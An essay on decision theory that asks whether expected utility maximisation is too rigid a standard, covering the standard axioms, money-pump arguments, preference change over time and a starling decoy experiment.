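# Is Maximising Expected Utility Too Rigid a Standard of Rational Choice?

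## What expected utility theory asks of an agent

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how to choose when one is unsure what a choice will lead to. An agent who follows it gives each possible outcome a number, called its utility. An act's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and the agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility. Daniel Bernoulli proposed the idea for gambles over money in 1738, and it now underlies much of economics and much of the philosophy of practical reason.

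An old objection to expected utility theory is that it treats utilities as fixed, although the value of things changes. The philosopher Tim van Gelder made this objection in 1995, and Sotala quotes him with approval in *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*. Van Gelder wrote that utility theories "conceive of the utilities themselves as static values" and cannot explain well how or why they change. He added that these theories leave out the motives that give an outcome its utility, and a person's wavering while she decides.

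Decision theorists concede much of this. Strohmaier and Messerli (2023) acknowledge in *Preference Change* that the field has assumed static preferences for most of its history, although human preferences plainly change. In *Where do preferences come from?*, Dietrich and List (2013) similarly admit that rational choice theory starts from an agent's preferences and does little to explain their origin.

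Van Gelder, though, was writing about how people actually decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* separates that question from how they should decide, since the fact that people depart from the theory does not settle whether they are wise to do so. To count against the theory as a standard of rationality, the objection would instead have to be that the theory forbids a sensible agent to value food more when she is hungry, or to change her mind about what she wants. Whether it forbids either depends on what the utilities are assigned to, and at what time.

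### The rule and its numbers

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a walker is deciding whether to carry an umbrella. She has two possible acts, the weather has two possible states, and their combinations give three outcomes, each with a utility.

| | Rain (probability 0.6) | No rain (probability 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry but encumbered: 5 | dry but encumbered: 5 |
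| Leave it at home | wet: 0 | dry and free: 10 |

The general formula for the expected utility of an act *a* is

EU(a) = Σ p(o | a) · u(o)

where the sum runs over all the outcomes *o*, p(o | a) is the probability of the outcome if the agent performs the act, and u(o) is the outcome's utility. Taking the umbrella leads to the same outcome in either weather, so its expected utility is 5. Leaving it at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. She should take the umbrella. (Philosophers dispute whether p(o | a) should measure how strongly the act indicates the outcome or how far the act brings it about. The two come apart in special cases, such as a game against someone who has already predicted one's choice, and the umbrella is not one of them.)

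If the utilities are instead 4 for dry but encumbered, 2 for wet and 8 for dry and free, the order of the three outcomes stays the same but the advice flips. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4, and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4. The utilities therefore represent how large a risk the walker will run, as well as how she ranks the outcomes. With the first set, she is indifferent between carrying the umbrella and an even chance of staying dry without it, because 5 is halfway between 0 and 10. With the second set, she is indifferent when that chance is one in three, because 4 is a third of the way from 2 to 8. The two sets describe walkers with different attitudes to getting wet, so the actual 0.4 chance of a dry day is too low for the first to leave the umbrella behind but high enough for the second.

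If we double every utility in the first table and add 3, the two acts' scores rise from 5 and 4 to 13 and 11, but their ranking doesn't change. The same is true of any positive linear transformation, which multiplies every utility by a positive constant and adds any constant. The zero point and unit of utility are therefore arbitrary, much as they are for temperature, but the ratios between differences in utility are not.

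### What the theorems prove

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave an argument for averaging in this way that starts from preferences and assumes no utilities. Their agent compares lotteries, which are gambles whose prizes have known probabilities, and her preferences among them obey four axioms.

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
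- Transitivity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if she ranks B between A and C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- Independence: if she likes B at least as much as A, then she likes a gamble that yields B with probability p, and otherwise C, at least as much as the same gamble with A in B's place. This holds whatever C and p are.

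Each axiom has its critics. Completeness looks doubtful when the options are very different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives the example of choosing between two more people learning to read and two more people living to sixty. Many theorists therefore require only that an agent's preferences can be extended to a complete and coherent set. The usual defence of transitivity is that a trader with cyclical preferences will accept a series of trades that leaves her with what she started with, but less money. Continuity seems wrong to people who think they would never risk their life for $10, but they would cross a road to pick up a $10 note, which carries a small risk of death.

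Independence has had the hardest time. The French economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known counterexample in the early 1950s, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version with a hundred numbered tickets. In the first choice, one option pays $2,400 whichever ticket comes up. The other pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. Many people take the sure $2,400. In the second choice, tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing under either option, and everything else stays as it was. Now many people go for the $2,500. No utility function fits both choices. Tickets 35 to 100 pay the same under both options in each choice, so they cancel out, and the sure thing is better only if

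0.34 u($2,400) > 0.33 u($2,500) + 0.01 u($0)

while the second choice requires the opposite inequality. A common explanation is that winning nothing is worse when one has turned down a certain $2,400. If so, "$0" was never one outcome. "$0 after refusing a sure thing" and "$0 when nothing was sure" are two, with two utilities, and the contradiction disappears. Defenders of the theory make this move in case after case.

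Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. They also proved that this function is unique up to a positive linear transformation. The averaging rule is thus a consequence of the axioms. The axioms constrain how an agent's preferences at one time fit together, but they do not restrict what may count as an outcome or connect her preferences at different times.

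Most decisions, unlike lotteries, do not come with known probabilities. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed how to derive the probabilities, as well as the utilities, from an agent's preferences. In his theory an act is a function that assigns an outcome to every state of the world, where states describe whatever the agent is unsure of and cannot control. If her preferences among acts satisfy his six axioms, there is exactly one probability function over states, and a utility function over outcomes (again unique up to a positive linear transformation), such that she prefers whichever act has the higher expected utility. Her beliefs can be inferred from the bets she prefers. For example, if she would rather bet on a coin landing heads than on it landing tails, for the same prize, she thinks heads more likely.

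That inference works only if the prize is worth the same to her however the coin lands. Savage needed to assume that how good an outcome is does not depend on the state in which it occurs, an axiom often called state-independence or state neutrality. Suppose the prize is a glass of lemonade and the bet is on the weather. One agent thinks hot and cold equally likely, and values lemonade at 8 in the heat and 4 in the cold. Another thinks heat twice as likely as cold, and values lemonade at 6 in any weather. Both value getting nothing at 0. For both, the bet on heat is then worth 4 and the bet on cold is worth 2, so wagers for lemonade cannot show whether an agent prefers the bet on heat because she thinks heat more likely or because she values lemonade more in the heat.

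Savage's solution was to make the outcomes more specific. If the outcome is "lemonade in hot weather" rather than "lemonade", its value no longer varies with the weather. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out a problem with this. Savage's proof requires preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including acts that produce the same outcome in every state. So there has to be an act that delivers "lemonade in hot weather" on a cold day, and the agent has to have a view on how good it would be. In *Decision Theory*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma gives a more extreme example, an act that brings her great happiness even if the apocalypse comes tomorrow. The more specific the outcomes, the more of these impossible acts there are. This is a real weakness in the theorem, but it seems less serious for the practice of maximising expected utility, which only requires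 comparing the acts that the agent could perform.

Richard Jeffrey's 1965 theory avoids the problem by treating acts, states and outcomes alike as propositions that the agent would be more or less pleased to see come true. She then needs no preferences about impossibilities. But her preferences no longer fix a single probability function, and two functions that disagree about which events are more likely can fit the same preferences.

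### A guide or a summary

On what Thoma calls the realist reading of these results, utility is something an agent has and can consult, such as the strength of her desires, and she ought to choose by it. On what Thoma calls the constructivist reading, a utility function is only a theorist's summary of the agent's preferences, which is possible if they are coherent. Savage presented his theory in the constructivist way.

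Realists and constructivists about utility give agents different advice. A realist can ask herself how much she wants each outcome and how likely it is, calculate each option's expected utility, and act on the answer without checking her preferences against the axioms. But she needs an argument for averaging. Richard Pettigrew, as Thoma reports, argues that utility captures everything the agent cares about and that the best estimate of an unknown quantity is its expected value, so she should go by expected utility. For a constructivist, "maximise expected utility" can only mean "have preferences that satisfy the axioms". An agent has no utility function to maximise unless her preferences satisfy them, and if they do, she has nothing further to do.

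The strength of Van Gelder's complaint depends on which reading of utility we adopt. If utility is a summary, we should expect it to leave out the motives behind an outcome's value, because nobody offered it as an explanation of them. When the preferences change, the theorist writes a new summary. The complaint is stronger if utility is a guide, because an agent who acts on Tuesday on utilities she worked out on Monday may be pursuing things she no longer wants. The theorems do not establish the realist's reading, because they show only that a coherent agent can be described as maximising expected utility, and other descriptions may fit her choices just as well.

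### Choices in sequence

The umbrella is a single choice. For a long run of choices, economists, engineers and computer scientists generally use a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state *s* and takes an action *a*. She receives a reward r(s, a), which is a number, and moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the present state and action. She looks for a policy, a rule that picks an action in each state, with the highest expected value of

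r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 three steps away is worth 7.29 now. If the rewards are bounded, a factor below 1 also keeps the sum finite when the process never ends.

This is expected utility theory with a particular kind of outcome and utility function. The outcome is the whole history, meaning every state and action from start to finish. The act is the policy, which together with the transition probabilities determines the probability of each history. The utility of a history is its discounted sum of rewards. The formula for EU(a) then applies unchanged.

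The general theory allows any utility function over histories. The decision process allows only those that add up step by step, use the same reward function at every step, discount at a constant rate, and score each step by the state and action at that step. For example, a patient's aim of taking exactly one pill a day does not fit if the state records only the time, because the reward for taking a pill cannot then depend on whether she has already taken one that day. The aim fits if the state also records this. Expanding the state in this way accommodates many aims, but some combinations of aims fit no single reward function.

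The word "state" means different things in Savage's theory and in decision processes. For Savage, a state is something outside the agent's control, and the value of an outcome must not depend on it. In a decision process, the state can include the agent's own condition, such as how hungry she is, and the reward often depends on it. The two uses don't conflict, because the state in a decision process is part of what happens to the agent and so belongs to the outcome in Savage's terms.

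Constant discounting also prevents an agent's preferences from reversing merely because time passes. Suppose she can have a reward of 8 in two steps or a reward of 10 in three. With γ = 0.9, the two are worth 6.48 and 7.29 now, so she plans to wait for the larger one. Two steps later they are worth 8 and 9, and she still prefers to wait. Both values have grown by the same factor, so their order is unchanged. A standard decision process of this kind therefore builds in a stability that the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms do not require.

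### Four senses of "fixed utility"

People who call utility fixed, whether as a boast or as a complaint, may have any of four things in mind. The utility function may be

1. fixed over bare objects, so that a meal has one utility and that is that;
2. fixed over outcomes that include the agent's internal state, so that a meal eaten hungry has one utility and a meal eaten full has another;
3. fixed over whole histories, so that what came before the meal and what follows it can matter too;
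4. the same function at every time of choice, so that the agent ranks the same fully described outcomes on Tuesday as she did on Monday.

A simple example shows how they differ. A woman chooses between a bowl of stew and an hour's nap at noon, and again in the evening. She is hungry at noon and stays hungry until she eats. Her utilities are as follows:

| | Hungry | Full |
|---|---|---|
| Stew | 10 | 1 |
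| Nap | 4 | 4 |

At noon she eats the stew, and in the evening, when she is full, she takes the nap. No utility function over bare objects can fit this, because stew would have to score both higher and lower than a nap. The table is the same at noon and in the evening, and only her place in it has changed. Utility over whole histories is fixed as well. If she discounts the evening by 0.9, stew followed by a nap is worth 10 + 0.9 × 4 = 13.6, a nap followed by stew is worth 4 + 0.9 × 10 = 13, two bowls of stew are worth 10.9 and two naps 7.6, whenever she calculates them. To test whether she uses the same function at both times, we can ask her in the evening, while she is full, what she would like for lunch tomorrow, when she will be hungry again. If she orders the stew, she still ranks stew-when-hungry above a nap-when-hungry, even though she is not hungry now.

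Bernoulli had already argued that the value of a prize depends on how much the player has. A lottery ticket with an even chance of 20,000 ducats may be worth 9,000 ducats to a rich man but not to a pauper, although the prizes are the same. The theory has had this flexibility since its beginnings, so an objection that assumes a fixed utility for "a meal" or "a ducat" targets a view its founder rejected.

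Redescription means adding hunger, wealth, time or the rejected options to the outcomes, so that choices which looked inconsistent fit one utility function. Savage's lemonade and the refused certainty in Allais's lottery are examples. Economists do this routinely. *Accounting for Changing Tastes* (Jacobs, 2016) finds that when observations challenged the assumption of fixed preferences, economists mostly responded by adding arguments to the utility function, such as habit, status and reference points. Thoma takes from James Joyce a rule for when to stop. A description is still too coarse if the agent would strictly prefer the outcome with some further circumstance to the same outcome without it. Following this rule strictly would produce decision tables that no one could fill in. Joyce accepts this, and lets real agents use a coarser table if they have good reason to think it would lead to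 the same choice. Critics also worry that with enough redescription any behaviour would count as rational.

The amount of detail needed to describe an outcome depends on the agent. If the woman has eaten stew three days in a row, she may choose the nap at noon however hungry she is. Her utilities are then not fixed over combinations of meal and hunger either, so we have to assign utilities to whole histories of meals or add "days since something different" to her internal state.

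A preference change is a change in how the agent ranks the same fully described outcomes, as distinct from a change in her beliefs or circumstances. Suppose that on Monday the woman ranks eating stew on Tuesday, while hungry, above taking a nap on Tuesday. Overnight she loses her taste for meat. On Tuesday she is as hungry as she expected to be and has learned nothing new about the stew, but she now ranks the nap higher. Adding the date to the outcome does not help, because the outcome she ranked on Monday already included it. If she had foreseen the change on Monday and already ranked a stew she would not enjoy below the nap, her ranking would have stayed the same and only her circumstances would have changed. If she had merely learned that the stew was off, that would be a change of belief, since she never wanted a stew that would make her ill.

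*A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change* (Dietrich and List 2009) describes the standard theory in economics and political science as one in which an agent's fundamental preferences are fixed from outside, and her preferences over options change only in response to new information. Dietrich and List think this leaves out changes that come from experience, or from a psychological shift that doesn't involve learning a fact. In their model, only some properties of an option affect an agent's preferences at a given time, and her preferences can change when the set of those properties changes.

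Dietrich and List fairly criticise the standard practice, but the theorems do not require it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and Savage's, apply to an agent's preferences at a single time, so she could satisfy all of them on Monday with one utility function and on Tuesday with another. Anyone who thinks changing functions is irrational needs a further argument, about plans and the losses from abandoning them.

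Inconstant behaviour alone is not enough to identify which kind of change has taken place, and it can occur without either. Sotala describes decision field theory, a psychological model from 1993 in which a person's attention drifts between the possible payoffs of each option until one option has gathered enough support. The same person facing the same choice can choose differently on different days, even though, as Sotala observes, the payoffs in the model do not change. An observer who sees only that the woman took stew at noon and a nap at night cannot tell whether she has a fixed utility that takes account of hunger, her tastes changed, or her attention drifted. He would need to know how hungry she was and what she had ordered in advance.

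## The money-pump argument and a trader whose tastes change

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved what follows if an agent's preferences satisfy their axioms, but the proof doesn't show why she should satisfy them. The most general reason defenders offer is that an agent who violates the axioms will, in some situations, knowingly pay for something she could have had for free. A series of trades that leads to this is called a money pump.

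Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, retells the first money-pump example, from 1955. A new professor holds a contract for a full professorship at $5,000. He would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000 because the pay is much better. He prefers being an associate professor at $5,500 to being an assistant professor because the title is more prestigious and the pay only slightly lower. For the same reason, he prefers the full professorship to the associate position. He pays the dean $20 for each swap, and after three swaps he has his original contract back and is $60 poorer.

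### Going round in a circle

Suppose a trader prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. She starts with A, and a dealer charges her 1 for each exchange.

| Offer | She gives up | She gets | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | B | 1 |
| Second | B | C | 2 |
| Third | C | A | 3 |

She has A again but is 3 poorer, and the dealer can start over. The price could be much lower than 1, because the argument requires only that someone who really prefers B to A will pay some amount, however small, to get it.

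No utility function fits these preferences, since u(B) would have to exceed u(A), u(C) exceed u(B), and u(A) exceed u(C). The money-pump argument therefore supports transitivity, or at least the part of it that rules out cyclic preferences.

Transitivity can also fail without a circle. A coffee drinker who cares only about taste might be unable to tell one lump of sugar from two, or two from three, but able to tell one from three and prefer three. Gustafsson turns such cases into circles by adding small charges. If the drinker would pay more than 2p to have three lumps instead of one, she prefers three lumps at 2p to one lump for free. She also prefers one free lump to two lumps at 1p, and two lumps at 1p to three at 2p, because each time she saves a penny on a difference she can't taste. This assumes that a penny is enough to break her indifference.

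The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains a flaw in the pump in the table. If the trader knows all three offers in advance, she can reason backwards from the last. At the third offer she would pay to swap C for A, so accepting the second means ending up with A again after paying 3 in total. She would rather pay 1 and keep B, so she accepts the first offer and refuses the second. A trader who doesn't know about the later offers could still lose 3, but then the dealer has profited from her ignorance, and her preferences need not be at fault.

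A cleverer dealer can beat foresight. In a version that Gustafsson developed with the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz, the trader again starts with A, and the dealer makes these offers in order, stopping as soon as she accepts one:

1. Pay 1 and keep A.
2. Swap A for C, free of charge.
3. Swap A for B, free of charge.

She would take B at the third offer. Her choice at the second offer is therefore between taking C now and getting B at the third, and she would take C. So her choice at the first offer is between A with 1 less and C. She prefers A to C, so she pays. She foresees the whole scheme and still pays to keep A, which she could have kept for free by refusing all three offers. Gustafsson adds further rounds to raise the total she pays above $1,000,000, provided that adding the same small sum to every option doesn't change her preferences.

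### Ways out of the circle

The trader might resolve to refuse every offer. At the third offer, though, she would have to turn down B while preferring it to A. Whether a plan can give her a reason to do that is discussed later, under resolute planning. She might instead redescribe the outcomes again, by saying that she hates being pumped and so "A with 1 less, when I could have kept A" is worse for her than plain "A with 1 less".

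Gustafsson replies that it is irrational to care about this. The trader already knows that she will not end up with A for free, so she should treat its loss as a sunk cost. He counts two outcomes as different only if an agent may rationally prefer one to the other. This is stricter than Joyce's rule, which requires only that she does prefer one. Gustafsson accepts that this goes beyond a purely formal decision theory. Some limit of this kind does seem necessary if transitivity is to rule out any preferences.

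Gustafsson thinks it is irrelevant whether such a dealer will ever turn up, because whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on the luck of her situation. A forum essay, *Why you must maximize expected utility*, considers an agent who violates the axioms only when nobody can take advantage. It argues that someone who wants to save as many lives as possible should find it odd if the better plan at 12:01 depended on which options she had at 11:59.

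In *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, Levy removes the dealer from the argument. If we offer the trader A, B and C at once, she will prefer one of the others to whichever she takes. Her preferences cannot settle a choice, and the lost money is only a symptom of that. This seems to me a better account of what is wrong with her preferences than one based on the loss, and it needs no assumptions about foresight or sunk costs.

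Other critics say that the argument proves too much, because even an agent with impeccable preferences can be led into a loss. Suppose a dealer adds a little money to A each time the trader accepts an offer, and the offers never run out. If she never stops accepting, he takes everything back and charges her a fee. Each offer looks good to her, but accepting them all leaves her worse off. Gustafsson answers that if she predicted that she would accept all the later offers, she would refuse the first, so rationality can't require her to accept them all. She may miss out on some money, but he distinguishes this from paying for what she already had.

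### The other axioms

Gustafsson's money pump for independence can be run on one of his own examples, a man who prefers $1 million for certain to an even chance of $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. The second pair of options is the first pair with a one-in-three chance of nothing mixed into each option, so under independence his preference should not reverse.

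Suppose he already owns the one-in-three chance of $3 million. To win, he must first survive a draw, which he has a two-in-three chance of doing, and then win a fair coin toss. The dealer offers to leave the gamble alone for a small fee. If the man refuses and survives the draw, the dealer will offer him $1 million in place of the coin toss, and he knows he would accept. Refusing the first offer therefore amounts to taking a two-in-three chance of $1 million, which he likes less than what he has, so he pays the fee. However the draw and the coin turn out, he is worse off by the fee than if he had refused both offers.

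This argument works only against agents whose preference actually reverses. Gustafsson needs completeness and transitivity as premises to derive the full axiom. To extend the argument to the preferences in Allais's lotteries, he uses another money pump and the principle that one should not choose a gamble that is worse in every equally likely case.

For continuity, he claims only something close to a money pump. Someone who would accept no risk of death, however small, for a second candy bar would pay a fixed sum to remove an arbitrarily small risk. The dealer can then collect that sum in exchange for a minute chance of having to give something up.

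A Dutch book is the corresponding argument about beliefs. If someone thinks rain 60 per cent likely and no rain 60 per cent likely, she will pay 60p for each of two bets, one that pays £1 if it rains and one that pays £1 if it doesn't. She spends £1.20 and gets back £1, whatever the weather. Another Dutch book, with bets placed over time, targets anyone who updates her beliefs by a rule other than conditionalization. To conditionalize is to adopt the probabilities one previously had on the supposition of what one has now learned. Dutch books defend the probabilities in the expected utility formula, while money pumps defend the ranking of options. Levi argues in *Money Pumps and Diachronic Books* that such threats of exploitation do not show that rationality requires either acyclic preferences or conditionalization.

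### Can an agent refuse to compare?

Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* gives an example of preferences that violate completeness. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album prefers neither. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it, but it doesn't. Philosophers call this a preferential gap, and no single utility function can represent her preferences.

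A simple pump lets her swap the egg for the album, and then the album for the egg with a dollar less. She might accept both, since neither goes against her preferences. But she might also refuse, so the dealer can't count on his dollar. Gustafsson therefore adds a rule of caution: don't pass up an option if doing so could leave you with something worse and could not leave you with anything you prefer. He then has the dealer make four offers to the owner of the egg, again stopping at the first she accepts:

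1. Pay $1 and keep the egg.
2. Pay $2 and keep the egg.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

At the fourth offer, she might choose either option. At the third, she should take the album out of caution, since otherwise she might end up with the album and a dollar less. At the second, she is choosing between the egg with $2 less and the album, and might choose either. So at the first, out of caution, she should pay $1 rather than risk paying $2.

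Thornley proposes that the trader avoid the money pump by never settling for an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. If she refuses to pay $1 for the egg, she will not then pay $2 for it, and if she refuses the album, she will not then take the album with a dollar less. She can refuse all four offers and keep her egg. Thornley shows that this policy never makes her act against a preference, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows the offers in advance and she can reason backwards.

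Gustafsson had already considered a similar policy. He grants that the policy would defeat his pump if rationality required it, but he can't see why it would be irrational to deviate from it. By the fourth offer, the free album is gone, and the trader doesn't prefer the egg to the album with a dollar less. He also thinks the rule of caution applies even if she is certain which option she would pick later. That is hard to accept, because if she is certain she will never take the worse deal, she has nothing to be cautious about.

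As a side effect of the policy, once she has turned down the egg, she will always choose the album over the egg with a dollar less, although she has no preference between them. After enough refusals, an agent who follows the policy may behave as if her preferences were complete.

Thornley was responding to a common argument in AI safety. It holds that advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility, because "coherence theorems" prove that any other agent is liable to choose a strategy it considers worse than another available one. He went through the theorems people cite and found none that proves this. Losses do not appear in the theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, or Jeffrey. Dutch book arguments concern beliefs. The complete class theorem, a result about policies for acting on observations, does concern strategies of this kind, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

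Thornley is therefore challenging a prediction about what such systems will do, whereas Gustafsson is arguing about what rationality requires. Thornley only needs to show that an agent with gaps in its preferences could sensibly follow the policy. If completeness fails, Gustafsson's arguments for full transitivity and full independence lose a premise. But his money pumps against circular preferences and against the man with the $3 million gamble are unaffected, because neither relies on completeness.

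Two recent papers support the view that incomplete preferences can be rational. *Choices without preferences* (*Psychological Review*, 2025) rejects completeness both as an ideal and as a description of people, and develops an account of rational choice without it. In *Small amendment arguments*, Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) derive the conditions under which tests like the extra dollar on the egg reveal a gap in preferences, and conclude that the tests need not show any problem for rational choice.

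A critic in the discussion of Thornley's post answered with a small theorem. Let p(x, y) be the amount an agent would pay to move from situation x to situation y, and suppose that no round trip has a positive total price. Then if p(x, y) and p(y, z) are both positive, p(z, x) must be negative, since otherwise a dealer would profit from taking the agent from x to y to z and back. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that it rules out only circular preferences. The critic acknowledged two of its assumptions, that the agent has a price for every pair (completeness) and that her prices don't change over time.

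### Tea in the morning, wine in the evening

Plenty of sensible people break that second assumption. Suppose a woman holds a card that gets her one drink each morning and one each evening. A wine card gets her wine both times, and a tea card gets her tea. She likes tea in the morning and wine in the evening, and the shop charges 1 to exchange one card for the other. She starts Monday with a wine card, so she pays 1 for a tea card that morning and 1 to change back that evening. If she does this every day, by Sunday night she has made fourteen payments and holds a wine card again.

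On paper this looks like the cyclic trader's ledger. But say that the drink she wants is worth 5 to her and the other is worth nothing:

| | Value of drinks over the week | Paid | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange every time | 14 × 5 = 70 | 14 | 56 |
| Never exchange | 7 × 5 = 35 | 0 | 35 |

She is 21 better off for having traded. Keeping the wine card would have cost her nothing, but she would have had wine at breakfast. Each time she paid, she got a drink she wanted at that moment, and she could not have had the same week of drinks without paying.

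She also passes Levy's test. If we offer her tea, wine and water at any moment, she can pick one and be content with it. If we ask her in the morning what she would like that evening, she says wine. Her ranking of dated outcomes, such as "tea on Monday morning" and "wine on Monday evening", never changes. A single utility function over whole days of drinks describes her, and she maximises it by continuing to pay. *A confusion about preference orderings* makes the same point about agents who pay to go round in a cycle, arguing that orthodox theory can count them as rational if they care about a sequence over time rather than their state at each moment.

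Adding dates to the options doesn't make every cycle of preferences coherent. Suppose the trader also develops a taste for sherry, and for one evening's drink she prefers wine to tea, sherry to wine, and tea to sherry. The dealer can run the pump before she has drunk anything, and she will have paid for a drink she could have had for nothing. Adding the exact time to each option would make her preferences coherent, though strange, but only if she really cared whether she drank tea at 7.02 or 7.03.

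### When the ranking itself reverses

A third trader has ordered one drink, a glass of wine, for Friday evening. Every morning she would rather have tea on Friday, and every evening she would rather have wine on Friday. From Monday morning to Thursday evening, she can change the order for a fee of 1 each time. If she always acts on her current preference, she changes the order eight times. She ends up with the wine she first ordered and has paid 8 in fees, without drinking anything in the meantime.

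This time the loss is real, because she ends up paying 8 for Friday's wine when she could have had it for free by doing nothing, and both in the morning and in the evening she prefers having it for free. Yet her preferences are never circular. In the morning she ranks tea above wine, in the evening she ranks wine above tea, and each ranking satisfies the axioms. As with the woman who lost her taste for meat overnight, adding the date to the outcomes doesn't help.

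Foresight helps her here, but it can't always protect someone whose later preferences oppose her earlier ones. She can see that on Thursday evening she will want wine and will pay for it if she has to, so paying for tea that morning would be pointless. The same reasoning applies to each earlier morning, so she leaves the wine order alone. But if she begins Thursday morning with an order for tea, and the shop offers to make it unchangeable for 1, foresight leads her to accept. She knows that otherwise she will pay 1 that evening to switch to wine, so she pays to lock the order. She ends up with tea and 1 less, although she could have had tea for free by leaving the order alone all day.

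The philosopher Brian Hedden raises a different objection, comparing the victim of a money pump to the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player does what is best for themselves, and the result is worse for both than one they could have achieved together, yet we do not conclude that either is irrational. Gustafsson replies that the comparison fails for his pumps because the players want different things, whereas the trader wants the same things throughout. If that is why it fails, the comparison seems to hold for the woman with the Friday order, because her morning self and her evening self want different things and between them waste money.

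Gustafsson does not think it is irrational to revise a preference. He argues only that an agent who has to give up a circle of preferences to avoid being pumped has conceded that the circle was a problem. The Friday trader has no such circle, and the axioms do not require her morning and evening preferences to agree. She may have good reasons to want them to agree, particularly if she can predict the reversals, but her losses alone do not show that rationality requires it.

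A sure loss therefore shows that an agent's preferences are irrational only if four fairly strict conditions hold. First, she could have got the same fully described outcome without paying. Second, she knew all the offers in advance. Third, she ranked the outcomes in the same way throughout. Fourth, that ranking required her to pay even though she looked ahead. The cyclic trader meets all four when she faces the dealer who asks for his 1 up front. The tea drinker fails the first, because her money bought her better mornings and evenings. The Friday trader fails the third, so her loss shows only that her earlier and later preferences conflict. The owner of the egg fails the fourth if Thornley is right, since her preferences allow her to keep the egg and pay nothing.

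## Starlings whose choices depend on hunger

The tea drinker's preferences depend on the time of day, so anyone who knows the time can allow for them. But an animal's appetite depends on how much it has eaten, which an experimenter can change without noticing. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004) argued in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* that some reports of irrational choices by animals may have arisen this way.

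Several of those reports concerned the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the requirement that a preference between A and B not depend on whether C is available. People often violate it when a seller adds a decoy, an inferior option that makes one of the others look better. Biologists had reported similar violations in honeybees, hummingbirds and jays. But animals can't be told about the options as people can, and have to learn about them by eating. As a result, an animal trained with a decoy may come to the test more or less hungry than one trained without it.

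### The decoy experiment

Schuck-Paim and colleagues trained wild-caught starlings to peck at coloured keys. One peck started a delay, the first peck after the delay released food, and the bird then waited 60 seconds for the next trial. The main choice was between a key that gave more food later and one that gave less food sooner, and there were also two decoys.

| Option | Units of food | Delay (seconds) | Food per second of delay | Food per minute, including the 60-second wait |
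|---|---|---|---|---|
| More food, later | 5 | 10 | 0.5 | 4.3 |
| Less food, sooner | 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Slow decoy | 5 | 20 | 0.25 | 3.8 |
| Small decoy | 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.9 |

The slow decoy gives as much food as the first option but takes twice as long. The small decoy is as quick as the second option but gives half as much. Food per second of delay predicts starlings' preferences well, so the researchers made this ratio equal for the two main options, and also made the two decoys equal to each other. But the slow decoy supplies four times as much food per trial as the small one, so birds that train with it are better fed.

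The researchers measured how strongly the birds preferred the larger, later food under three conditions. In each condition, every bird received a high-intake treatment, matching the slow decoy, and a low-intake treatment, matching the small decoy.

- Without decoys, ten birds received free food in the amounts the decoys would have supplied. They preferred the larger, later food more strongly when they had eaten less (F(1,8) = 12.1, p < 0.008).
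- With decoys and no control of intake, six birds tended to shift in the same direction (p = 0.06).
- With decoys and extra feeding that equalised intake, six other birds showed no detectable shift (p = 0.677).

(F compares the variation between treatments with the variation left over. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the treatments made no difference.)

In the group with uncontrolled intake, the difference between the treatments also grew during each session, as the birds' total intakes diverged (p = 0.006). Within a single treatment, lighting the decoy key alongside the other two made no detectable difference to the choice between them. The birds preferred the larger, later food less strongly in the treatment with the slow decoy, which is the opposite of the usual decoy effect. Psychological theories predict that the slow decoy should make that option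 more attractive, because it offers the same amount of food as the decoy after a shorter delay.

A researcher who ignored intake could still have concluded that the birds were irrational. One common test of rationality is regularity, the rule that adding an option should never increase the share of choices that go to an existing one. The birds with uncontrolled intake chose the smaller, sooner food more often from three keys in the high-intake treatment than from two keys in the low-intake treatment (p = 0.049). A researcher who didn't know that the birds had eaten more in the high-intake treatment would have attributed the increase to the third key.

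Schuck-Paim and colleagues infer that the birds were responding sensibly to their own condition. If each extra unit of food adds less to a bird's chances of surviving and breeding than the one before, the larger meal has a bigger advantage for a lean bird than for a well-fed one. This does not fully explain the choices, because the larger option had the better long-run rate of food in both treatments, so a strict maximiser of food intake would have chosen it every time. The researchers also assume that animals keep sampling the worse option, but do so less often when they lose more by it. Expected utility theory can explain why the loss changes with hunger, but the sampling needs a separate explanation.

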